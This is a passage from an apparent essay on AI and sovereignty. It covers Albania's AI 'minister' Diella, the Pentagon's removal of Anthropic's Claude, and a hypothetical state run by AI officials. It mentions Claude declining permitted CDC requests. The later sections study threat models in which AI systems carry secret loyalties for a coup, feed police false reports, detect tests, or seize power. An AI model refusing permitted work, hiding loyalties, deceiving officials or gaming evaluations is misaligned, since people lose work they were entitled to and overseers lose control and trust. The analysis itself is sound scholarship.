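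On 18 September Diella's avatar addressed parliament from a large screen and complained that people had called it unconstitutional. Rama had to give it the floor, citing the decree and using his own speaking time, according to *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

### What Diella has done in procurement

Five months after the announcement, Diella was still a chatbot. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become a system that makes decisions on its own. That same month, Diella won a government innovation award at a summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries.

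The software that eventually evaluates bids may not be Diella. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, Brojka (2026) concluded from her enquiries that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs e-Albania, would buy a different AI system for procurement. She considered the announcement about Diella to be political communication bordering on public relations.

Amendments to Albania's procurement law in 2024 already allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions and monitor how companies carry out their contracts. AI may also help to suspend and restart a tender automatically when a bidder complains. Brojka objects that the amendments do not specify how AI will be monitored or which institution is liable when it goes wrong.

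The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. On 17 November 2026 Rama said that his government was ready to start building the new electronic system. The agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reproduces the speech, in which he said that Diella would oversee the technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but was still being prepared for these tasks. Diella had apparently not evaluated any bids fourteen months after the announcement.

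Rama also said that contracts negotiated without competition had fallen from 31% of all procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the past year. If the figures are right, people achieved this with ordinary rules and software, so the decline is not evidence that Diella works.

Some tender work is moving from the ministries to a human organisation, the Centralised Purchasing Operator. This specialised state body, which a United Nations agency is advising, will plan and run tenders for the ministries. Rama said in the same speech that losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand, page by page, and that "decision-making will again be human", according to Gazeta Shqip's *"Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni", kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin*. He also announced a second assistant, called Gjon.

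The officials who award a contract therefore still sign and answer for it. It is less clear who would answer for a faulty AI score that misled them. The decree makes Rama responsible for Diella, but that does not necessarily make him liable to a company that lost a contract because of the score.

A lawsuit over Diella's appearance is a small example of who now answers for Diella. The actor Anila Bisha had let the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year, and says nobody told her that the avatar would become a minister. She is suing Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the private company that helped produce the avatar.

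### What the Constitutional Court decided

The challenge came from 39 members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party, more than the one-fifth that the constitution requires for such a case. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and had given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law. In their view, this interfered with other institutions' powers and avoided the constitutional safeguards for appointing a minister.

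The court announced its decision on 8 October 2026. It noted that it had never had to consider AI before, then set out a principle that favoured the challengers: the use of AI cannot change who exercises public powers or who is accountable for them. According to the text in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers.

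The challenge still failed because the court found that none of its powers of review covered the two provisions. It can review normative acts, which lay down general rules, but the provisions about Diella had a legal effect only on Rama as an individual and created no new powers or structures.

The court can also settle disputes between state institutions over their powers. It said that such a dispute may exist even if the institutions deny it, but the 39 members were not a party to one and no institution's action had directly affected them. The last possible ground for review was the court's power to check whether a constitutional official is eligible for office and properly appointed. The court found no actual official whose appointment it could check, regardless of what the decrees called Diella.

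The court explained this last point in its full reasons, published on 9 November. It found that Diella is a program without legal capacity, so it has no rights and cannot act independently in law, and that the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. The court described Diella as an instrument for processing procurement data. It found that Diella was not a ministry either, since it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes these passages. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court also held that the prime minister had the power to create such a platform.

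Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have annulled the provisions as incompatible with the constitution.

That result is defensible. The majority accepted that the decrees had some legal effect on Rama, and the challengers complained that no law provided for it. By treating the effect as merely individual, the court avoided deciding whether the president could impose it. Oddly, the ruling on eligibility also means that the court could have reviewed the appointment of a human minister who failed one of the legal requirements, but not the naming of a program that could meet none of them.

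The majority would answer that there was nothing to annul because no appointment had taken place. This is persuasive as long as everyone understands that the title is not an appointment. The government kept its decrees, but it can no longer plausibly argue that they gave Diella a minister's authority. The challengers lost the case but got a clear statement of the principle they cared about.

### A title without an office

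An office consists of the powers and duties that the law gives whoever holds it. A minister can sign orders, must answer questions in parliament, and can resign. Even a minister without a department can vote in cabinet. Diella has the title of minister but none of these powers or duties, and it could speak in parliament only because Rama gave it his speaking time.

It also fails all four tests of de facto sovereignty. It has no final say, because people award the contracts. The government could switch it off and continue procurement as before, although users of e-Albania would lose some help. No official has had to decide whether to treat its rankings as binding, since it has apparently not produced any. Strangers address Bisha as "Minister Diella" in public because they recognise her from television, which is not evidence that they accept the system's authority.

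Diella does not control enforcement either, because it does not sign contracts or pay suppliers. The automatic suspension of tenders deserves closer attention. If software could halt a purchase as soon as a complaint arrived, and restart it after processing the reply, its output would take effect before any official acted. Officials would still be in charge, however, if they could lift or restore the suspension themselves.

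The result of the irreversibility test could change too. Rama wants the new system to keep a virtual file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that companies no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. After some years, companies might be unable to bid, and officials unable to run a tender, without these files. Brojka advises the government to avoid becoming tied to one supplier.

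The Mughal emperor Shah Alam also held a title without power, but his was left over from an empire his family had once ruled. Rama gave Diella its title in advance, for powers it might receive later.

### If officials follow the ranking

The court's principle concerns the legal transfer of power, but officials can come to rely on a system without one. Suppose the Centralised Purchasing Operator is buying a heating system for a hospital. Price counts for 60% of each bid's score and quality for 40%. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and more expensive bids get proportionally fewer. An AI system reads the bids and scores their quality.

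| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1,000,000 | €1,100,000 |
| Price score | 100 | 90.9 |
| Quality score | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 88.0 | 90.5 |

The system ranks bid B first, and three officials sign the award. If the system had given B 80 points for quality, B's total would have been 86.5 and A would have won. Anyone can check the price scores with simple arithmetic, but the award depends on a judgment about quality that the officials may never have made themselves.

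Under the court's ruling, the officials have exercised the power and the system has only processed data. This is legally correct, and useful because the officials cannot escape responsibility by blaming Diella. But, as with the American telephone charges, the same legal conclusion would hold even if the officials had opened neither bid.

Albanian officials would have a strong reason to follow the ranking. According to figures Brojka cites, 30 former high officials have faced prosecution for corruption and ten officials have been convicted. An official who rejects the top-ranked bid may have to explain to a prosecutor why a supposedly incorruptible system was wrong, while one who accepts it has little to explain. Disagreeing with the system looks more suspicious as its reputation for honesty improves. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed warned that human knowledge could be lost to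 "unquestioned automated use".

Officials who followed the ranking only to protect themselves would not accept it as a standard in Hart's sense, but the same companies would get the contracts as if they did. A losing bidder could use the court's principle to argue that the officials had unlawfully left the decision to a machine. To succeed, the bidder would probably have to prove that the officials had not considered the bids, and their signatures would suggest that they had. The European test of whether a decision-maker draws strongly on a score depends on actual reliance, but it comes from a law that protects individuals, and most bidders are companies.

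Rama's promise of manual checks may therefore matter more than the ruling. A losing company knows its market and has money at stake, so it is much better placed to find a mistake than a benefit recipient searching for old payslips. The company would need to see the reasons for the quality scores as well as the totals. Manual checks would work less well for the earlier stages that Diella is also supposed to oversee. If the technical specifications describe a boiler that only one manufacturer makes, other manufacturers may not bid, and a company that never bid is unlikely to check the evaluation closely.

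Even if officials relied completely on the rankings, Diella would not necessarily be in charge. The court called it an instrument, and somebody has to set its criteria and choose its training data. Brojka warns that a system trained on corrupt past tenders would go on favouring the companies that had won them, while making the results look more legitimate. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials of AKSHI, in an investigation of suspected irregularities in the agency's own tenders. On Diella's first anniversary, the agency was still under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Nobody has proved these allegations. But if officials signed whatever the system ranked first, a technician who had no title and did not sign the award could choose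 the hospital's heating supplier by taking ten points off bid B's quality score.

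## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Diella was named a minister before it had any part in procurement. The US military, by contrast, had been using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, for about two years when the government decided in early 2026 to stop using it, after a dispute with the company over two clauses in the terms of use. The dispute became a test of practical irreversibility because the Pentagon had to remove a supplier whose product was already part of its intelligence systems.

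### Two forbidden uses

Anthropic began supplying a version of Claude for national security work in March 2025 and a few months later won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It also held a top-secret clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the military used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven.

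Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who could set the limits.

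On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

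Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

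### What the government feared

Commanders plan operations around their tools, so they need to know that a tool will work when an operation starts. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's technology, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits.

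Michael pointed to two incidents. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports in the court record linked this incident to the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

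The government's case also has a democratic basis. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but they cannot remove Amodei. On this view, if Congress has not banned a use of AI, a supplier should not be able to ban it by contract.

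### What Anthropic said it was selling

Anthropic replied that it was only setting terms for its own product. Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The department could still use autonomous weapons and conduct such surveillance with another company's software or without any.

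The company also said that once it has delivered a model, it cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what the military asks the model. The model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The limits in the terms of use were purely contractual. The government did not dispute any of this evidence in California, and it conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

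This shows that the fear of a remote switch is unfounded, but a model can also refuse a task because of how its maker trained it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judges in Washington noted that built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

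The government's better argument is therefore about future models, which the Pentagon will want and Anthropic will train. Tests cannot cover every request an officer might make in a war. But that is true of any supplier's models, and the government's only reason for treating Anthropic differently was that it no longer trusted the company.

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that Hegseth had used two separate laws, and that a different court reviews his use of each. Both cases are about the same refusal, but the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

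The first law, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation under this law, along with Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) left the Pentagon free to change supplier lawfully. The administration then withdrew the labels and let officials and contractors keep using Claude, according to *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (AM 590 The Answer).

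Lin gave final judgment on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing that the Fifth Amendment required. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk and that the designation was arbitrary. The government won on one claim, about the separation of powers.

The second law dates from 2018 and gives the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power of review. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In its *Order* (2026), the judges thought that making the military keep an "unwanted vendor" during a war would be worse than a financial loss to one company, but they did not decide who was right. For the time being, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies.

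On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. The test, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the point about the missing switch by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him describing the prospect of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

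Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberate subversion and deception, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress had not meant the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

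Her reading fits the facts better. Anthropic put its two limits in a contract that the Pentagon had worked under for two years, whereas a saboteur hides what a product will do. Katsas's reading would also cover a company that sells the army a lorry with a speed limiter and mentions the limiter in the manual. His ruling is easier to defend if one thinks that judges should not choose a military's suppliers, but the department did not need a finding of risk to stop buying from Anthropic. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed that it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

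The two courts could rule differently on the designations without contradicting each other because the laws differ. The D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts did disagree about motive, as Lin thought the government was retaliating for criticism and Katsas thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, since it let Anthropic avoid the label by accepting the term. It does not explain why Trump's order covered agencies with no part in national security, or why Hegseth forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business, two measures that look much more like punishment.

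On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

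### Seven months to replace Claude

The Pentagon worked to replace Anthropic's models while the legal dispute continued. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

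The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October. The removal took about seven months and finished roughly a month after the 180-day deadline, which fell at the beginning of September. It was late because Claude was in several different systems, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

Michael did not say what the move cost. He said it had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the failed negotiations, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but nobody has described a mission that suffered. Other companies bore some of the cost. Trade associations told the California court that contractors had lost contracts and would have to re-engineer products built with Claude.

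The government's interest in Anthropic's newer models also suggests that the company would be hard to replace. In April Anthropic began offering Mythos, a model with unusual skill at cybersecurity, to selected organisations for defensive work. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", senior White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos. News reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it.

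Lin took these talks as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The talks are also evidence that the government depended on Anthropic. The government could replace Claude with a rival of similar quality, but it may have had no equivalent to Mythos.

### What makes replacement expensive

The cost of replacing an agent is a fairly direct measure of how irreversible the delegation is in practice. Even a cost that the principal can afford gives the agent bargaining power. For example, a ministry that would lose $60 million by changing supplier should rationally accept unwelcome terms that cost it $50 million.

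Suppose a ministry gets $20 million of benefit a month from an AI system. Moving to a rival's system takes seven months and costs $60 million in testing and staff time. If the old system keeps running until the new one is ready, the ministry loses only the $60 million. If the old system stops on the first day, the ministry also loses seven months of benefits, or $140 million. If the rival's system is also worth $2 million a month less, the ministry loses another $120 million over the next five years.

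| | Old system runs until the new one is ready | Old system stops at once |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's system is as good | $60 million | $200 million |
| Rival's system is slightly worse | $180 million | $320 million |

A ministry that can absorb a $100 million loss can change suppliers only if the old system keeps running during the switch and the rival's system is as good. The Pentagon seems to have been in that position. Claude kept working during the transition, Anthropic had no technical means of stopping it, and several rivals had models good enough for the work. If the Pentagon had been the only customer of the only capable supplier, the same order might have been an empty threat.

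Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. It now has several installed, so the next replacement should take much less than seven months.

The Pentagon could also change the model without rebuilding everything around it. Maven, which belongs to the data company Palantir, stayed in place with its users and its connections to the military's data. Similarly, Parliament could recover control over the East India Company because the Company's officials stayed at their posts. The work on Maven moved quickly, which suggests that an AI model may be one of the easier parts of such a system to replace. Removing Palantir would probably take longer, though nobody has tried it.

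### Refusing, stopping and deciding

Trump and Hegseth described Anthropic's two clauses as an attempt to run the military. Hegseth wrote that the company wanted "to seize veto power" over operational decisions. That description conflates three powers a supplier might have: to refuse to sell, to stop a system already in use, and to decide what the state does.

Anthropic had the power to refuse, but a refusal withholds only one company's help and leaves the state free to carry out the project. If the Pentagon had used other software to surveil Americans, Anthropic could not have prevented it.

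Refusal would be more powerful if every capable supplier refused on the same terms. Weber's point that indispensable workers gain power only if they can stop together and hold out applies to companies as well. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit, but their employers' models still replaced Claude. Even a united refusal might fail, because the government could try to compel the companies under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do.

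The power to stop a system in use is more dangerous, because it can take effect when there is no time to find a replacement. Seven months is a short time to change suppliers, but it is no help to an officer whose targeting software fails during a three-hour raid. The difficulty of replacing a supplier therefore has to be judged over the time available for the decision, even if the supplier might be easy to replace over a year.

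Anthropic did not have the power to stop models it had delivered. A supplier with that power could become a ruler only if it also gained the power to decide what the state does. An electricity company can black out a parliament, but it does not govern unless it can repeatedly use that threat to get the laws it wants, without the state seizing its power stations or finding another source of electricity.

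The telephone call that Michael described would have brought Anthropic closest to deciding what the military did. If the Pentagon had been relying on Claude for an operation that the terms prohibited, and had to ask Anthropic for an exception, the company's answer might have settled whether the operation went ahead. The offer to consider exceptions gave the Pentagon more freedom on paper, since the answer would otherwise always have been no, but in practice it would have put a company executive in the chain of command for that operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its two limits, and there is no sign that such a call ever took place.

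Of the three powers, only the power to decide would make a supplier a ruler, and only if the supplier kept it when the state objected. Anthropic did not come near this. When it refused, the government cancelled its contracts, removed its products and threatened its business with other customers. Anthropic had to ask the courts for protection and got only part of what it asked for.

The replacement of Claude is good evidence that the state still ruled in this case, but generalising from it would be rash. The Pentagon had been using Claude for only two years, mostly for analysis, and rivals were ready to take over. A military that had relied on one company's models for fifteen years, and no longer trained analysts to work without them, could have the same legal power to dismiss the company but depend on it too heavily to use that power.

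### The company and the model

Anthropic's power also differs from Claude's influence. The company could set terms, train new versions and withhold them, but it could not see the military's requests or the model's answers. If Claude had left an important report out of an intelligence summary, the omission might have changed an officer's decision without anyone at Anthropic knowing. The company could influence such choices by Claude only in advance and in general, through training.

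Changing suppliers removed Anthropic's power but left AI's role much the same. ChatGPT and Grok took over Claude's work on Maven. AI's role may even be growing on the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

The Pentagon would have to take AI out of Maven for a while to find out how much officers depend on the models, and see whether analysts reached the same conclusions in time. Since it has already replaced Claude with Grok, it could learn something with less effort by giving Grok the intelligence files Claude was given and comparing the results. If the two models picked out different reports, and officers had acted on whichever model they had, then replacing Claude would have changed military decisions that neither Anthropic nor xAI knew about.

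## A state whose officials are AI systems

When the Pentagon replaced Claude, the officials who signed the order, the engineers who rebuilt the software and the analysts who carried on with other models were all people. In a hypothetical country, AI systems gradually take over such jobs while the law stays the same. Parliament meets every January whether or not anyone summons it, and can end any delegation at a month's notice. The judges are human. Over ten years the country hands AI systems its tax assessments, then benefits, then procurement, and finally police dispatch.

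### Tax, benefits and procurement

The AI tax system assesses every return and sends out the bills. Taxpayers can appeal to a court, and the collection staff obey the finance minister. The ministry has few trained assessors left, but parliament can still take the work back, because a solvent state can borrow for a year while it trains new ones.

Benefits leave much less time. Two million people receive a payment every fortnight, and many of them have no savings. The ministry has kept 1,000 caseworkers, who can each decide 20 claims a day. Together they could decide 200,000 claims in the ten working days of a fortnight. If parliament switched the system off, the other 1.8 million people would get nothing that fortnight.

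The ministry could also, more crudely, repeat the last fortnight's payments from a saved list while it recruits. If 2% of claims change each fortnight, the list would be wrong for 40,000 people after one fortnight and for about 460,000 after half a year. That would be unfair and expensive, but the country could probably bear it for the six months it takes to train more caseworkers. Parliament's power to end the delegation may therefore depend on whether the ministry has a saved list and can pay from it without the AI system.

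The procurement system is the first whose work affects the other systems. It writes the specifications, ranks the bids and awards the contracts, including those for the government's computers. If parliament votes to replace the AI tax system, the procurement system runs the tender. If it had learned from past tenders, it might favour the current supplier. Parliament can still meet and vote unaided, as Hobbes's test requires, but it needs an AI system's help to carry out its decision. Parliament could avoid this by having people buy the government's AI systems.

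Even then, the country could end the arrangement by force. If the procurement system kept paying a contractor after a court ordered it to stop, police could walk into the data centre and disconnect the system.

### Police dispatch

The dispatch system decides where each patrol goes and what the officers know before they arrive. If it gave low priority to a bailiff's request for help at the data centre, no patrol would come. The police commissioner could still phone a station and send officers directly, but only if someone had kept a list of who was on duty.

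The system could also mislead officers into doing something they would never knowingly do. Most would refuse a computer's order to arrest members of parliament. But if it falsely reported armed intruders in the chamber, they would rush in and learn the truth only when they got there. They could then stop and warn their colleagues to ignore the system. The country would lose this protection if it replaced the patrols with machines as well.

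| Work done by AI systems | Who has the final say? | Can parliament take the work back? | Who controls enforcement? | Whom do officials recognise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Courts | Yes, within a year | The minister | Parliament |
| Benefits | Courts | Yes, with a saved payment list | The minister | Parliament |
| Procurement | Courts | Yes, if people buy the replacements | The minister and the police | Parliament |
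| Police dispatch | Courts, if officers hear of their rulings | Only with the officers' help | The officers and the dispatch system | Parliament |
| Police patrols | Whoever commands the systems | Only if the systems comply | Whoever commands the systems | Depends on the systems' instructions |

Of the four transfers, handing police dispatch to AI systems is the one that shifts delegated authority toward de facto sovereignty, because parliament might need the police to reverse the other three. The shift is partial as long as the officers are human. Once machines also patrol, a statute or court ruling takes effect only if the machines act on it.

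### Why states have needed their citizens

Nobody in this country set out to give up power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary incentives could bring a state to this point even if no AI system ever sought power. Governments that keep slower human administrations may fall behind their rivals. AI officials may also cost less in the long run, and a ruler who controls them need not fear that they will take bribes or build a following of their own.

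States serve their citizens partly because of elections, but Kulveit and colleagues think that the state's dependence on its people may matter more. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. It cannot treat soldiers' families too badly, and its police may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue can become less responsive to their citizens because they no longer need their taxes.

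If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the state's work, the other forms of dependence would weaken too. Elections might continue, and people would still be sovereign in name. But politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law was.

Weber's point that slaves were indispensable but powerless does not refute this, because groups of taxpayers and soldiers have sometimes managed to withhold their taxes or service collectively. But a general strike like the one against the Kapp Putsch would have little effect on a state that did not need the strikers' work.

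The comparison with oil states supports a more limited conclusion than Kulveit and colleagues draw. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remains one. Working institutions can evidently survive when a state stops depending on its people in one way. But Norway still needed its people as soldiers, police officers and officials, so its example does not show what would happen if a state did not need them at all.

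If people lose their jobs, the state can tax the companies that own the AI systems and share out the money, but this could also make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. In the imagined country, many more than two million people would be on benefits, and a government could threaten to cut off any of them.

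### Orders that nobody refuses

Someone could also use AI officials to seize power quickly. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, which Kapp could not get. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) argues that a small group could remove this obstacle by using AI systems to do the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, or someone who helped build them might have given them a secret loyalty. If obedient AI systems had run the ministries and the central bank in 1920, Kapp would have needed only the ability to instruct them.

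Suppose a plot requires 200 officials to carry out unlawful orders, and each has a 1% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 87%. If copies of a single AI model fill all 200 posts and respond alike, the chance is 1%. In practice, human officials do not decide independently, because they watch one another, as the courtiers did when Zhao Gao called a deer a horse. One refusal rarely stops a coup, although it can encourage others to refuse.

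The same calculation can favour parliament. If the developers successfully trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, the copies in all 200 posts refuse at once, and the plotters cannot bribe or frighten any of them. Replacing people with copies of one model therefore makes the outcome depend on how well a few developers did their work and who can change the model afterwards.

It also joins two of the four tests. In Rhodesia, the judges who recognised a constitution did not run the prison, and they took almost three years to change sides. In the imagined country, copies of the same model may both check whether an instruction is lawful and direct the machines that carry it out. In that case, anyone who can change the model's instructions can change what the officials recognise and what the police enforce in a single afternoon.

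In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) finds a similar problem with a superintelligent system that has limited powers to govern. Accountability and the power to correct mistakes are partly separate safeguards for a central bank, but they begin to fail together when a system is far more capable than its supervisors, because both depend on people's ability to understand what the system is doing. The imagined country could restore some separation by buying its police and tax systems from different suppliers, though the models might still share weaknesses if the suppliers trained them in similar ways.

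### Who would be ruling?

When an AI system obeys an order, somebody else may be in charge. Suppose the prime minister loses a vote of confidence and tells the police machines to keep the new ministers out of their offices. If the machines obey, the prime minister rules through them. If the supplier has secretly trained them to follow its instructions first, the supplier could rule. If they let the new ministers in because the statute requires it, parliament is still in charge. The system itself would be sovereign only if it pursued an aim that none of these parties had given it, and none of them could stop it.

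These four possibilities may look the same for years, because nobody gives conflicting orders. But investigators can copy an AI system and put the copy through a thousand invented constitutional crises, which they could not do with the Rhodesian police. The results are useful only if the copy behaves as it would in a real crisis, which is doubtful if it can detect the test.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* thought that if AI systems took over a country and then handed it to the person who had instructed them, this would be some evidence that the systems did as they were told. But the participant also thought that such a person would make it very easy for disobedient systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A dictator without human guards would be like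 Hobbes's monarch who cannot wake unless his minister consents.

The supplier's role is already a practical question in Germany, where the federal government has operated AI agents in 17 municipalities since March 2026 and authorities run most of their AI on American platforms. A US law, the CLOUD Act, can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad, but access to a town's data does not give the American government control over the town's decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, Huck (2026) asks whose authority sustains an official decision when the system behind it runs on a platform the state does not control. Huck raises the more limited concern that German authorities who do not control the records might be unable to reconstruct the grounds for a decision, which would leave a court unable to tell who had made it.

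### Can an AI official accept a rule?

For Hart, a legal system exists only if its officials accept the rules for identifying, changing and applying the law, while ordinary citizens need only obey the law. If AI systems cannot accept a rule, the imagined country would stop having a legal system in this sense when its last human official left, even if it continued to collect taxes.

In *HLA Hart’s Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials*, the law student Sonia Knowlton argues that computerized officials cannot accept rules, because acceptance involves self-criticism. In Knowlton's view, a machine may register that its output was wrong, but it cannot reflect on its own conduct, and someone else has to point out the mistake.

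To illustrate the problem, Knowlton describes a computerised legislature that monitors how people behave. When enough people act the same way and react with hostility to anyone who does not, the computer turns the behaviour into law. The computer could predict that drivers will stop at a red light without understanding that they treat the light as a reason to stop. Hart thought an observer who recorded only such regularities would miss a whole dimension of social life.

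This is a good objection to a legislature that works by counting hostile reactions, but AI officials need not work that way. A current model can check a draft decision against a statute, find that it relied on a repealed section, withdraw it and explain why. It can also criticise another system's draft for the same mistake. Hart said people may accept a legal system out of self-interest, from an unreflecting traditional attitude, or because they want to do as others do. If people can accept a rule without reflecting on it, it is hard to see why an AI system would need deep self-reflection to do so.

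Huck grants that a language model may produce the same decision as a human lawyer, in the same words. He objects that assenting to the rule of recognition means taking part in a social practice open only to agents who can take on obligations and bear responsibility. Having a caseworker sign the model's draft without reviewing it does not solve the problem, because the caseworker did not act on the reasons in the draft.

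Officials' consistent use of a rule as a standard seems to be enough to settle who rules, because Hart's ultimate rule exists only in officials' practice. If every AI official treats parliament's statutes as binding, rejects drafts that conflict with them and refuses a minister's unlawful order, parliament's law governs the country. Huck may still be right that nobody has taken responsibility for their decisions, but that is an objection to the decisions' legitimacy.

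The harder problem is that someone can change the standard AI officials follow. Human officials also learn to accept rules through training, but nobody can retrain all of them overnight. Knowlton considers counting the programmers as officials, so that somebody in the system could accept its rules. The country's rule of recognition might then be the shared practice of a few dozen software company employees whom most citizens could not name.

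### When the loss is permanent

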